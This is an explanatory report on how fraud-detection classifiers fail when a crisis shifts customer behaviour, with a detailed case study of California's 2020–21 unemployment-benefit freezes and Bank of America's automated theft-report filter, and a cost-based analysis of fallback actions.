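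The repair is much less effective if fraudulent accounts' scores depend heavily on the same features. If 80% of fraudulent accounts and 4% of ordinary ones had shown each feature before the crisis, the likelihood ratio would still have been 20. But removing both features would lower the average fraudulent score by 1.6, and the bank would catch only about 150 frauds for the same number of false alerts. Both calculations assume that the features contribute separately to the score.

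The bank can reduce a feature's weight instead of dropping it. It can estimate the denominator of the new likelihood ratio without labels, because almost every account is ordinary. If 5% of all accounts show a new device this week, about 5% of ordinary accounts do. Dividing the old fraud figure of 10% by 5% gives a ratio of 2, which lowers the weight from 3.0 to 0.7. This repair is quick, but it assumes that thieves have not changed their behaviour, which only an audit can check.

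The bank should also measure combinations of features. A model that adds the two reduced weights would give the pair a ratio of 4, indicating theft, although the pair's true ratio in the evacuation is 0.2.

Removing a feature from a model built of decision trees is harder, because the trees use features in combination. The bank can enter a harmless value for everyone, such as "known device", but other features may carry the same information. A new phone, for example, often comes with a new internet address and a new browser. A safer approach is to train reserve models in advance, such as one without device features and another without location features, and test them in normal months, so that the bank knows how much performance it would lose by switching to each one before it has to.

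### Choosing features for stability

A bank could also build its main model from features that change little over time. The study of network attacks by Michel and colleagues offers a way to measure this. For each feature, they compare successive periods and record the average change in its distribution, the average change in its spread, and the average distance from its starting point. With each of these scaled to run from 0 to 1,

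stability = min(1 − (change in distribution + change in spread)/2, 1 − distance from the start)

Taking the lower of the two parts prevents a feature that drifts slowly in one direction from passing as stable.

The researchers warn that stability is not enough, because a feature whose value never changes is perfectly stable but contributes nothing to detection. Account currency would be an example at a bank where every account is in euros. They therefore kept only features that had stability scores above 0.75 and that a model had relied on in training. One measure of how groups of connected machines changed had a stability of 0.90, but the model did not use it.

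The stability score also uses no labels and pools attacks with normal traffic, so it can't reveal a change in how a feature relates to attacks. At a bank where one account in 1,000 is fraudulent, the score would almost entirely reflect honest customers.

The features that are most stable in quiet months can become unreliable in a crisis, because they rest on firm habits that a shock can break overnight. People keep the same phone for years, for example, so device features would score very well for stability until an evacuation. A bank should therefore calculate stability over periods that include disruptions, such as storms, strikes and power cuts, and should not rely on a high score from quiet months.

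Michel and colleagues tested their features on two months of traffic from 2016. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and about 0 for guessing. The table shows the results for the half-week in which the traffic changed most.

| Features | Model trained once, on the first two days | Model retrained on the preceding half-week |
|---|---|---|
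| Basic traffic data | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Stable selection | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Basic data with all measures of connected groups | 0.42 | Also fell sharply |

When the model was trained once, the stable features did far better than the basic data but not as well as the larger set from which the researchers had chosen them. In their worst period, their score fell to 0.07. When training and test data came from the same period, the stable features averaged 0.975, only slightly below the larger set's 0.989 and above the basic data's 0.934.

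The researchers seem to have calculated stability over the whole two months, including the weeks they used for testing. A live system could not do this, so its results would probably be worse. They also set the 0.75 limit by trial. A neural network performed poorly with every set of features they tried.

### How much recent data to use

Retraining can restore the separation between the groups if some of the available features still distinguish them. The bank has to decide how far back the training data should go. Suppose an evacuation began a week ago and the share of ordinary accounts showing a new device has risen from 0.5% to 10%, while thieves' behaviour has not changed.

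| Training data | Ordinary accounts with a new device | Likelihood ratio the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Past year | 0.7% | 15 |
| Past four weeks | 2.9% | 3.5 |
| Past week | 10% | 1 |

Only the past week's data gives the right answer, but if only a fifth of fraud reports arrive within a week, as in the audit example, the bank has probably labelled most of that week's frauds as honest. Suppose people start buying generators, and 1% of these purchases are fraudulent. The bank would see a fraud rate of 0.2% and conclude that generator purchases are five times safer than they are.

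Mao and colleagues found the same gap in Microsoft's data, where fraud rates for recent transactions were too low because some chargebacks had not yet arrived. They feed recent fraud rates into the model as features so it can respond to a new pattern without retraining. In their tests, this model ranked transactions better than a static one built on the same data. But fraud rates depend on the same late labels, so these features can't help much in the first days of a crisis.

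If the bank trains on frauds from the past year and honest payments from the past week, it will have plenty of both, but the model may learn to tell old payments from new ones. The model would then treat anything that appeared only recently, such as the latest version of the bank's app, as a sign of honesty. This is the same error as training on peacetime records of militants and wartime records of civilians.

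Tax and colleagues describe several ways to handle late labels. One is to train separate models on investigators' verdicts, which arrive quickly, and customers' complaints, which arrive later. Another is to estimate how long each label is likely to take and correct for the delay. If a fifth of reports would normally have arrived by now, a reported fraud rate of 0.2% suggests a true rate of 1%. If evacuees take longer than usual to report fraud, the corrected estimate will still be too low.

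Blocked payments also distort the training data, but giving more weight to each payment in a control group can correct for this. If the bank approves a random one in 50 of the payments it would normally block, each of those payments counts as 50 in training. Tax and colleagues warn that removing bias this way almost always makes a model's predictions more variable. A single unusual customer whose payments each count 50 times can noticeably change the result.

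Training on more data doesn't always help. In the network study, Michel and colleagues found that a model using all the measures of connected groups had an average Matthews coefficient 0.22 lower when trained on five days of data instead of two. They attribute the drop to features that are sensitive to the training period.

Frequent retraining doesn't guarantee a quick recovery either. When the traffic changed most, a model with the stable features scored 0.32 when trained on the first two days but only 0.09 when trained on the preceding half-week. Even a model retrained on the latest data has learned from the previous period, which may resemble the present less than an older one does. This suggests testing a retrained model against the old one on the same audited cases before replacing the old one, though a single dataset about computers doesn't show that a bank should avoid retraining.

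### Learning an attack as normal

If a bank retrains without checking what caused a change, it may train the model to treat an attack as normal. In the earlier example of thieves breaking into 5,000 accounts in one night, the fraudulent share of accounts with a new device rises from about 2% to about half, so a new device becomes much stronger evidence of fraud. But if the bank treats that night as typical, it concludes that new devices have become twice as common among honest customers and gives the feature less weight, halving its likelihood ratio from 20 to 10.

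Personal baselines have the same weakness over a longer period. If the bank recognises any device that has been in use for 30 days, it will also recognise the device of a thief who makes small, harmless-looking payments for a month.

Leaving accounts with very high scores out of the update is one precaution, but in an evacuation this would also exclude the evacuees, and the model would never learn their new behaviour. It is better to take examples of new behaviour only from the bank's random audit and from accounts whose owners it has confirmed through older contact details. This gives fewer examples, but the bank knows whether each one is genuine.

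By writing a rule, investigators can respond to a new attack faster than a model can. Tax and colleagues describe such rules as a stopgap until the model recognises the attack, and note that they can become ineffective soon after investigators add them. In a crisis, the bank should give each rule an expiry date, because a rule that blocks payments from one shelter's Wi-Fi may keep affecting residents long after the thieves have left.

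### When a new baseline can be learnt

Retraining is worthwhile only once people have settled into habits that will last a while. Evidence from Haiti suggests that they can do so sooner than the disorder of a disaster would imply. In *Predictability of Population Displacement after the 2010 Haiti Earthquake* (2012), Lu, Bengtsson and Holme studied the movements of 1.9 million mobile phone users from 42 days before the earthquake to 341 days after it. Within 19 days of the earthquake, the population of the capital, Port-au-Prince, had fallen by an estimated 23%. People travelled further than before, but their movements remained highly predictable and became slightly more so over the three months after the earthquake.

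Predictability here means the highest success rate any method could achieve in guessing a person's next location from their past ones. Someone who moves at random between two places has a predictability of 50%. Someone who spends every night in a shelter and every day at a market stall has a predictability close to 100%, even if they had never been to either place before the earthquake. High predictability can therefore come from a new routine that a classifier could learn but that the old baseline doesn't describe.

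The old records were useful too. People who left the capital in the first three weeks tended to go where they had been in normal times, especially where they had close social ties. A bank could therefore treat payments in a town where an evacuee spent last Christmas as less suspicious than payments in a town where she has never paid for anything.

These findings have limits for fraud detection. Phone records cover only people whose phones still worked, and they describe movement rather than spending. The findings also give an upper limit on predictability, which forecasts may not reach. Gao, Zhang and Zhou (2019) stress in *Computational Socioeconomics* that the same person can behave very differently at different times and places, so people who move regularly may not shop regularly. Even if people behave perfectly predictably, a classifier cannot distinguish them from thieves who behave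 the same way.

A bank can test whether habits have settled by setting each account's limits from its past fortnight of activity and counting how many accounts exceed them each day of the following week. If 1% of accounts exceeded their limits each day before the crisis and 6% do now, people are still changing their routines. When the share returns to about 1%, the past fortnight is a usable baseline.

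Some parts of a baseline take longer to learn than others. After 14 days, the bank can estimate Ilse's new average daily spending to within about half the day-to-day standard deviation. It can't estimate the level that she exceeds on only 1% of days, because 14 days will probably contain no such day. Pooling her records with those of 100 peers gives about 1,400 days of spending, and about 14 of them should be above a 1% level. The bank could therefore take the average from Ilse's records and the range around it from her peers'.

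### The second break when the crisis ends

When people return to their old habits, changes made for the crisis start to cause errors. Suppose the bank in case A raised its threshold to 4.5 and leaves it there after scores return to normal. The system now catches 67 frauds instead of 691, with only about three false alerts. Precision is 95%, so a team that watches precision would think the system had never worked better. An automatic rule that keeps the number of alerts constant would prevent this particular error, because it would lower the threshold when the number of alerts fell.

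A retrained model fails in a similar way. If it learned during the evacuation to give new devices no weight, it will keep doing so when they are once again a sign of theft. The four-week window is also too slow at the end of the evacuation, as it was at the start. One week after everyone has gone home, three-quarters of its data still come from the evacuation.

The bank probably can't switch all customers back on the same date. In Haiti, many people left the capital for a short time and a few stayed away for very long. In the third week after an evacuation, some customers will be at home, some in a hotel, and some looking for a permanent flat in another town.

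The bank can deal with this by keeping the old model running alongside the new one without acting on its scores. It then chooses between them for each account, according to whether the customer's recent behaviour is closer to the old baseline or the crisis one. Before switching an account back, the bank should confirm that the customer has returned, because a burglar using the phone she left at home would also match her old baseline.

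## How fraud checks froze unemployment benefits in California

Audits and retraining take weeks, and in the meantime an organisation has to handle the cases it suspects. The best-documented failure happened in California in 2020 and 2021, when a state agency and a bank relied on quick automated checks to stop payments to hundreds of thousands of unemployed people, many of whom had done nothing wrong.

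### The surge in claims and the fraud

California's unemployment rate rose from 4.3% in February 2020 to 16.2% in April. The Employment Development Department (EDD), the state agency that pays unemployment benefits, received nearly 2.4 million claims in April, about 13 times as many as a year earlier. These figures come from the California State Auditor's *Employment Development Department* (2021), a critical audit of the agency's fraud controls.

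Congress had just extended benefits to self-employed people, who have no employer to confirm they lost work. It also added $600 a week to benefits until July, and EDD automatically backdated new claims to the day the claimant reported losing work. An impostor with a stolen identity could therefore collect a large sum at once. In one case, EDD paid almost $22,000 for 26 past weeks to a claimant whose identity it never confirmed.

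Between March and December 2020, EDD paid $111 billion in benefits. About $10.4 billion of this went to 597,000 claims that it later considered possibly fraudulent because it couldn't confirm who the claimants were. More than 1,700 claims gave the same address. EDD estimated it had paid $810 million to about 45,000 claimants whose details matched those of people in prisons and jails.

Later estimates of fraud are higher. *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's budget advisers, reports that officials put suspected fraud during the pandemic at about $20 billion, 94% of it in temporary federal programmes. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) cites a federal estimate of $100 billion to $135 billion nationwide, or 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic.

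EDD was slow to respond. Until late July 2020, two employees stopped suspicious payments by hand, working from daily lists that could contain more than 1,000 claims. From April to August, the agency also waived a safeguard that normally holds payments while staff check a claimant's identity, because it mistakenly believed other safeguards would catch the same claims.

The waiver accidentally created something like the control group of payments that Booking.com always approves. EDD paid about 170,000 claims that it would normally have held, and later confirmed the identity of 93,000 claimants (55%). So even the usual hold would have delayed more honest people than impostors, although the 77,000 unconfirmed claims received about two-thirds of the money.

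### Three separate actions

From September 2020, the state and Bank of America, which paid the benefits on prepaid debit cards, took three main actions against suspected fraud. Some people may have faced more than one.

| Action | Who decided | When | How many | Where people had to prove their identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze of suspicious card accounts | The state, largely from a list the bank had drawn up | September 2020 | 344,000 accounts | With the state |
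| Automatic denial of theft reports | The bank | September 2020 to June 2021 | Over 100,000 cardholders in several states | At first with the state, from March 2021 with the bank |
| Screening of existing claims | The state, using a contractor's software | December 2020 | 1.1 million claims | Through an online identity service |

### Screening ten million claims

In December 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) had a contractor, Thomson Reuters, check nearly 10 million claims for signs of fraud. The software flagged 1.1 million of them. EDD stopped payment on these claims without warning and told the claimants to prove their identity through ID.me, an online service that compares documents with a selfie. More than 600,000 of the claims proved legitimate, according to the *LAO Report Overview* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2022). Those claimants went without benefits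 for several weeks.

That leaves at most 500,000 correct flags, or about 45%. *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), which the privacy group EPIC filed against Thomson Reuters with the US Federal Trade Commission, puts the software's "accuracy rate" at 46%. This figure is an upper limit on precision, because it counts as fraudsters everyone who didn't prove their identity.

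Figures from partway through the process show how misleading that is. On 18 February 2021, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*, the 1.1 million claims included:

- about 409,000 whose claimants had verified their identity;
- about 454,000 whose claimants had never opened the email asking them to do so;
- 71,000 whose claimants had given up or failed;
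- 10,000 whose claimants had started but not finished;
- 67,000 that EDD knew or suspected were fraudulent.

If only the last group was fraudulent, precision was about 6%. At least 190,000 more claimants, over a quarter of those who had not verified their identity by February, later proved legitimate, so an unopened email was weak evidence of fraud.

The Legislative Analyst's Office gives two reasons why honest people might not respond to such requests. Many had already used up their benefits, so they had little to gain, and others may have given up after trying and failing to send documents. Anyone who failed ID.me's automatic check needed a video interview, which required a good internet connection. In early 2022, the average wait for an interview was still 76 minutes.

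The 45% figure is an upper limit only if few impostors passed ID.me's check with stolen documents. The check also confirmed only identity, so it could not detect real claimants who had gone back to work and kept collecting benefits.

EDD also treated a missing reply as evidence in other cases. During the pandemic it disqualified 3.4 million claims because people had not supplied information it had requested, mostly identity documents, while each of its field offices had an estimated 450 pounds (about 200 kg) of unopened post. About 200,000 of these people appealed, and the appeals board overturned the decision in 78% of the appeals. People with strong claims were probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all 3.4 million may have been lower.

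The December screening also flagged more than 600,000 legitimate claims out of fewer than 10 million, a false positive rate of at least 6%. The rate was 0.5% in the earlier example of a bank with 100,000 remote payments a day. A wrong flag in California stopped a household's income, whereas at the bank it led to a declined payment or a message on the customer's phone.

The Legislative Analyst's Office suggests that EDD could have notified people and given them 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped paying. At the average state benefit of about $330 a week, 30 more days of payments on all 1.1 million claims would have cost almost $1.6 billion, if they were all still active. Up to $700 million of that could have gone to impostors, and the remaining $850 million or more would have gone to legitimate claimants, who instead had to wait for it.

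### What the software looked for

Thomson Reuters' software, Pondera, used several kinds of check. EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment*, its review of the software for the state legislature, lists checks based on death records, details shared by several claimants, "behavioral pattern matching" and other anomalies. It also mentions mailing addresses and imprisonment records. EDD keeps the exact rules confidential and does not publish how many of the 1.1 million flags came from each check. The last column in this table is a judgement about how each check could go wrong.

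| Check | Type | How an honest claimant might fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared home address | Address | Several people in one household lose their jobs |
| Shared internet address | Mostly address | Neighbours apply from the same library or shelter |
| Death or prison record | Identity | A record is out of date or belongs to someone with the same name |
| Behavioural pattern | Behavioural | Unknown, because EDD has not published the patterns |

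A crisis can weaken a check for shared addresses, even though the check doesn't measure habits. California had about 21 million workers in 2019. Suppose that all claims were genuine and spread evenly among them, and that each person lost their job independently of everyone else. If a claimant lived with one other worker, the chance that the other worker would claim in the same month was about 0.9% in April 2019 and 11% in April 2020. Two claims from one flat had therefore become a much weaker sign of fraud. Because 1,700 claims from one address were still a very strong sign, a higher threshold for the number of claims per address could keep most of the signal.

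The published figures are not enough to measure how much signal the pandemic removed from the behavioural checks. EDD started using the software in December 2020, so it had no results from a normal year for comparison. Identity theft had become more common, which could have raised the share of flagged claims that were fraudulent even if the checks separated fraudulent claims from genuine ones less well than in a normal year. The detection rate is also unknown, because measuring it would require a random audit of the roughly 8.9 million claims that the software did not flag.

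A large number of wrong flags does not by itself show that a crisis caused them. Gilman describes an automated system in Michigan that accused more than 40,000 people of unemployment fraud over two years, starting in 2013. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong, although there was no pandemic at the time.

EDD credits Pondera with preventing 703,378 fraudulent claims, worth $6.1 billion, in 2020. That count is about 200,000 higher than the number of flagged claims that remained unverified, so it must include other claims or some that later proved legitimate. EDD also compared the software's results with its own final decision on each claim. If EDD counted people who failed to respond as fraudsters, the comparison would overstate the software's precision.

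The estimate that ID.me blocked 2.64 million fraudsters has a similar problem. Between October 2020 and December 2022, about 2.62 million people tried and failed to verify their identity. Unless many of the blocked fraudsters were among the 1.1 million people who abandoned the process, the estimate counts everyone who failed as a fraudster.

In January 2022, a year after the mass stop on payments, EDD adjusted the software's rules to flag fewer legitimate claimants.

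### The freeze of 344,000 accounts

The state's first large freeze began with a list from Bank of America, which told EDD on 18 September 2020 that it believed more than 309,000 card accounts were fraudulent and planned to freeze them. EDD agreed on 271,000, added 73,000 of its own, and directed the bank to freeze all 344,000.

The following week, the bank froze another 53,000 accounts using its own criteria. It unfroze 51,000 of them on 4 October, after EDD objected that they did not meet the state's criteria. On 5 October, after a public outcry, EDD also asked the bank to unfreeze all 344,000 accounts, including those it had selected itself. The California State Auditor found no analysis to support this reversal.

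The bank refused, citing its duty under federal law to prevent fraud. It would release an account only after EDD had individually verified the holder's identity. An outside consultant judged 72,000 of the accounts to be low-risk, but by 10 December EDD had verified only about 7,500 people, or roughly 100 a day since the freeze. At that rate, it would have taken two years to clear the low-risk accounts alone.

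Many people blamed the bank for the whole freeze. When a legislator asked EDD's director on 7 October who had frozen the accounts, she described the freeze as part of the bank's fraud protection and did not mention the state's instruction. Claimants whose accounts were frozen would have had trouble finding out which organisation had made the decision, let alone how to challenge it.

### The bank's filter for theft reports

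Bank of America used its own filter to decide whether to refund cardholders who reported thefts from their accounts. *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, an announcement by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, says that many reports came from real victims. Others came from criminals who were already collecting benefits fraudulently and invented thefts to get more money.

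The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) describes the filter. Until late September 2020, an investigator could compare a disputed withdrawal with the customer's home and usual transactions, look at cash machine footage, or contact the customer. After reports surged that summer, the bank introduced a filter with three indicators. From 28 September, if a report met any one of them, the bank automatically decided that no theft had occurred and froze the account.

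The bank acknowledged in an internal presentation that month that identifying fraud would require reviewing individual accounts in detail, "which given the volume, is unmanageable". The CFPB concluded that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would sometimes be wrong.

The first indicator was extremely broad. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California explains in its *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025) that the indicator covered disputed transactions that used a PIN, which meant cash machine withdrawals. It was based on the type of complaint and did not measure whether anyone's behaviour was unusual, so its failures don't show whether behavioural features had lost their signal.

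Such a rule can't separate victims from liars if most people in both groups report cash machine withdrawals. If a third of theft reports are false, and 95% of false reports and 80% of genuine ones involve a cash machine, the indicator has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. It then raises the probability that a report is false only from 33% to 37%. Genuine thefts of this kind were a known risk because the benefit cards had only magnetic stripes, which criminals can copy. Most of the bank's other debit cards had included chips, which are more secure, since 2014.

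The filter also did not take into account a customer's usual card use, which could have supported a victim's report. One plaintiff, Lindsay McClure, told the court that someone had withdrawn $1,003 in Los Angeles while she was about 127 miles away, and that she had told the bank how far away she was. The bank closed her claim one business day later. Under its earlier procedure, an investigator could have compared the withdrawal with the places where she normally used the card.

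Between September 2020 and June 2021, the bank used the filter to reject about 188,000 theft reports without further investigation. The CFPB treats these rejections as wrong decisions, but its order doesn't include the number of false reports the filter stopped, so readers can't calculate the filter's precision from it.

The bank also used the filter to reverse more than 11,000 refunds that it had already investigated and made permanent, although the filter was a much cruder test than an investigation. Kuang Ting Chong, for example, had reported a $1,000 withdrawal, about twice his usual amount, in a city where he did not normally use his card. The bank confirmed his refund on 2 September, froze his account on 28 September and took the money back on 4 October. It repaid him in December, after he had sued.

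### The duty to investigate under Regulation E

US law already specifies what a bank must do when it can't settle a theft report quickly. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, require the bank to investigate in good faith and at least review its own records. To hold the customer liable, the bank must prove they authorised the transfer.

The bank normally has ten business days to reach a decision. It can take up to 45 days if it credits the disputed amount to the customer's account in the meantime. For some transactions, such as debit card purchases in shops, the limit is 90 days.

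The temporary credit is a fallback for slow investigations because it gives the customer the money while the bank finds out what happened. But the bank can lose money if a criminal invents a theft and spends the credit before the investigation ends. The filter shifted the harm from delay to the customer, who lost both the refund and access to the rest of the account.

### From freezes to blocks

People could not withdraw money from a frozen account or receive new benefits in it. They went weeks or months without income, and the CFPB reports that some faced eviction, foreclosure or the loss of their car. Between early October and early December 2020, a fault prevented the bank from freezing flagged accounts. It froze most of them on about 17 December, so some people lost access weeks after reporting a theft.

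To regain access, Californians generally had to prove their identity to EDD, even though the bank had frozen their accounts. The only exception was for people whose hardship reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer or the press. In July 2020, EDD had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it answered and resolved only 1% of calls. The bank had met EDD dozens of times that summer but did not tell the agency about the filter before introducing it.

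The bank told the court it had believed EDD was better placed to check identities. That might have made sense in a normal year, since EDD had approved the original claims. But by September 2020 the appeal route had almost no capacity, so even a small false positive rate would have left many people without money for months.

On 18 March 2021, the bank replaced freezes with blocks. A blocked card still did not work, but customers could regain access by proving their identity directly to the bank. This reduced the harm from a false flag without making the filter more accurate. The bank could have made the same change in September without better data or a new model, though it would have needed staff to handle the identity checks.

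The blocks did not help people the bank had refused to refund. The bank kept rejecting theft reports automatically until June 2021, when a court order in *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021) barred it from considering the filter's results for California benefit cards.

### Penalties and the bank's defence

In July 2022, the CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined it $125 million. The CFPB also ordered the bank to compensate customers, at an estimated cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The bank agreed to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying its findings.

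The order still allows the bank to use an automated filter on benefit cards, but the bank can't reject a theft report or freeze an account based on the filter alone. It must also let California cardholders try to prove their identity at its branches. Finally, it must assess how it would cope with another surge in benefit claims.

Bank of America argues that it faced fraud on an unprecedented scale and that any fraud strategy will inconvenience some honest customers. In a class action by California cardholders, it has also accused the plaintiffs of inconsistency, saying they first blamed it for failing to stop fraud and then for being too strict, according to Law360's *In re Bank of America California Unemployment Benefits Litigation*. The two complaints are compatible, because a bank can make cards too easy to copy and also be too quick to disbelieve cardholders whose cards criminals have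 copied.

The bank says it has already fully compensated everyone in the class, according to American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*. In June 2026 it asked the court to break up the class because of new evidence of benefit fraud, as Perera (2026) reports in *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes*. If some class members were impostors, the filter would have harmed fewer honest people than the size of the class suggests.

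On 18 August 2026, Judge Gonzalo Curiel rejected most of the bank's attempt to end the case without a trial. Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 Californians can pursue their claims, including those for triple and punitive damages. *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026), an account by Altshuler Berzon, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, says the ruling leaves open for trial whether the bank acted with malice or oppression when it introduced the filter.

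## Choosing what the system does when its scores fail

While staff audit a failing classifier, the bank must still decide whether to let each new payment through. If it keeps acting on bad scores, it cuts honest customers off from their money, as happened in California, but if it ignores the scores, thieves steal more. Any fallback can cause harm, so the bank has to compare the harms when choosing one.

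### The break-even rule

Let *p* be the probability that an account is fraudulent, *L* the loss that an action would prevent if it is, and *h* the harm the action would do if it isn't. On average, acting prevents a loss of *pL* and causes harm of (1 − *p*)*h*, so it is worthwhile when

pL > (1 − p)h, or equivalently p > h / (h + L)

If a fraud costs $500 and a wrongful freeze does $50 of harm, a freeze is justified only when the probability of fraud is at least 50/550, or 9.1%. A message asking the customer to confirm a payment might cost $0.50 in sending and annoyance, so it is worth sending when the probability is at least 0.1%.

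In the example of a bank with a million accounts, precision was 10% in normal times, so the average alert justified both sending a message and freezing the account. In the crisis, with the threshold unchanged, precision fell to 0.3% in case A, where everyone's scores rose, and to 0.2% in case B, where only honest customers' scores rose. In both cases, the average alert justified only the message. Freezing every flagged account in case B would do about $15.4 million of harm to prevent $346,000 of fraud.

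Few actions stop every fraud. If the message stops 60% of them, it prevents an average loss of $300 and is worth sending only if the probability of fraud is at least 0.17%. Both cases still meet that threshold. If the message stops only 30% because many customers tap "yes" without reading it, the threshold rises to 0.33%, and neither case meets it.

The bank should also compare actions with each other. A freeze does $49.50 more harm than a message, and if the message stops 60% of frauds, the freeze prevents $200 more loss. The freeze is therefore better only when the probability of fraud is above about 20%. Even in normal times, freezing the account on an average alert is better than doing nothing but worse than sending a message.

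Some actions also have a cost, *c*, such as a reviewer's time, that the bank pays whether or not the account is fraudulent. The rule then becomes p > (c + h)/(L + h).

### A separate probability for each case

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general principle of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost, using the probability for each case. Average precision is a poor substitute for that probability because it combines very suspicious accounts with barely suspicious ones.

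In normal times, an account that scores just above the threshold of 2.5 has a 2% chance of being fraudulent. The chance rises to 9.1% at a score of about 3.0. If the bank freezes all 6,900 flagged accounts, the fraud it prevents exceeds the harm to honest customers by about $36,000. Freezing only those above 3.0 raises this net benefit to about $183,000, because it spares 5,000 honest customers and misses only 205 more fraudulent accounts.

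This table compares each action with doing nothing and assumes that it stops every fraud.

| Situation | Accounts worth a message | Frauds among them | Accounts worth a freeze | Frauds among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 67,700 (score above 1.5) | 933 | 1,690 (above 3.0) | 486 |
| Case A | 67,700 (above 3.5) | 933 | 1,690 (above 5.0) | 486 |
| Case B | 308,900 (above 2.5) | 691 | Almost none (above 7.1) | Almost none |

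If the bank had relied on average precision, it would have frozen no accounts in case A, although 1,690 accounts there are as suspicious as those it normally freezes. In case B, the bank should freeze almost none.

These figures depend on recalibrated probabilities. If the bank used its old probabilities in case B, it would freeze everyone who scored above 3.0, about 150,000 honest customers and 486 thieves.

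On the first day, the bank doesn't know which case it faces. Freezing accounts that score above 5.0 would gain $183,000 in case A but lose about $50,000 in case B. Sending a message to everyone who scores above 2.5 would gain about $340,000 in case A and $190,000 in case B. If the message stops only 60% of frauds, those gains fall to roughly $140,000 and $50,000. The message is the safer choice until the audit results arrive.

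The harms and losses also differ from case to case. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (Elkan, 2001) describes work by Elkan and Zadrozny on problems where a decision-maker, such as the bank, has to estimate both costs and probabilities for each example. A freeze that does $50 of harm is justified only if the probability is at least 1% when $5,000 is at stake, or 71% when $20 is at stake. The harm also depends on the purchase. Declining Ilse's train ticket during the evacuation could leave her stranded, while declining a games console would just annoy her.

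### The range of fallbacks

A bank can choose from many fallbacks between a freeze and doing nothing. The table lists them roughly in order of how far they depart from normal working. The costs and weaknesses it lists are judgements.

| Fallback | Cost to an honest customer | How a crisis can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer to confirm | A few seconds | The customer may have no working phone |
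| Delay the payment | Hours or days of waiting | Fuel and medicine can't wait |
| Cap the amount | No large purchases | An evacuee may have to pay a month's rent at once |
| Ask for evidence the crisis has not affected | Time and effort | Documents may be in a flooded house |
| Send the case to a reviewer | A wait for the verdict | The queue may be weeks long |
| Abstain in doubtful cases | Depends on the default | The model may be confident when it is wrong |
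| Switch the classifier off | Little at first | Thieves may notice and attack more |

A confirmation message is a mild measure only if the bank doesn't respond harshly when customers fail to reply. If a fifth of the honest customers flagged in case B don't reply, and the bank freezes accounts after an hour without a reply, it will freeze the accounts of about 62,000 honest customers. The bank could instead let small payments through after an hour and wait longer for a reply on large ones.

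A delay helps only if something useful can happen in the meantime. The account's owner may see a notification, or a customer tricked into moving their savings may speak to a relative. A delay suits large transfers to new recipients much better than purchases in shops.

Caps reduce the loss from each fraud without identifying the thief, so they don't rely on accurate scores. Suppose the bank limits each flagged account in case B to $200, which saves $300 per fraud, or about $207,000 in total. If 5% of honest customers need to spend more that day, at a harm of $10 each, the cap costs about $154,000 and is just worthwhile. Capping all million accounts would save at most $300,000 and cost about $500,000. A cap also raises the probability of fraud needed to justify a freeze from 9.1% to 20%, because only $200 is left to lose.

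Extra evidence might be a fingerprint on a phone the bank already knows, or a call to a number it has held for years. Such evidence is better for clearing people than for identifying thieves. Suppose that in case B 70% of honest customers and 10% of thieves pass the check. The bank can then release about 216,000 honest customers. Thieves make up only 0.7% of those who fail, up from 0.2% before the check, because many honest people have lost their phone or papers. The bank should therefore look for other ways to clear those who fail, and shouldn't treat failure as proof of fraud.

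### When alerts rise fiftyfold

False alerts rise about fiftyfold in both cases, from 6,200 to about 308,000. A review team that can handle 7,000 alerts a day would need 44 days to review one day's alerts. If the team normally spends 15 minutes on each alert, finishing them all the same day would leave about 20 seconds for each. One Israeli officer reported spending that long on each name from Lavender.

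When the team can't review every alert, the order of review affects how many frauds it sees. If it takes alerts as they arrive, it will see about 22 frauds on the first day in case A and 16 in case B. If it starts with the highest scores, it will see about 690 in case A and 70 in case B.

Even unlimited staff would not fully solve the problem, because reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of frauds and wrongly judge 2% of honest customers to be fraudsters. In normal times, 83% of the accounts they call fraudulent really are. In case B, only 9% are, because reviewers misjudge more than 6,000 of the 308,000 honest customers. The bank therefore needs much stronger supporting evidence before acting on a reviewer's verdict in a crisis, just as it does before acting on a score.

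Software can help assign cases to the reviewers most likely to judge them correctly. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a system from the fraud-detection firm Feedzai that estimates each reviewer's chance of error on each case, then looks for the assignment that minimises the overall cost of wrong decisions within everyone's workload. In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced that cost by an average of 8.4% compared with simpler methods. A reduction of that size would make little difference to a fiftyfold overload.

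Their argument about when to set capacity is more useful in a crisis. They let the operator enter the available hours while the system is in use, without retraining, because people work shifts and take days off. They also advise against training the classifier and the assignment system together, because this lets the classifier do badly on cases that would normally go to people. If a flood then keeps half the reviewers from work, the classifier has to decide the cases it is worst at.

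### Chow's rule

A classifier abstains when it gives no verdict on a case. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, credits early work by Chow with formalising the trade-off between making errors and abstaining. Chow's rule is to abstain when the probability that the best guess is wrong exceeds the penalty for abstaining divided by the penalty for an error.

A fraud team has unequal costs, so its version compares three options. The expected cost is *pL* for letting a payment through and (1 − *p*)*h* for freezing the account, while a reliable review has a fixed cost, say $6. With the earlier figures, review is cheapest when *p*, the probability of fraud, is between 1.2% and 88%. Below that range the bank should let the payment through, and above it can freeze the account without a review.

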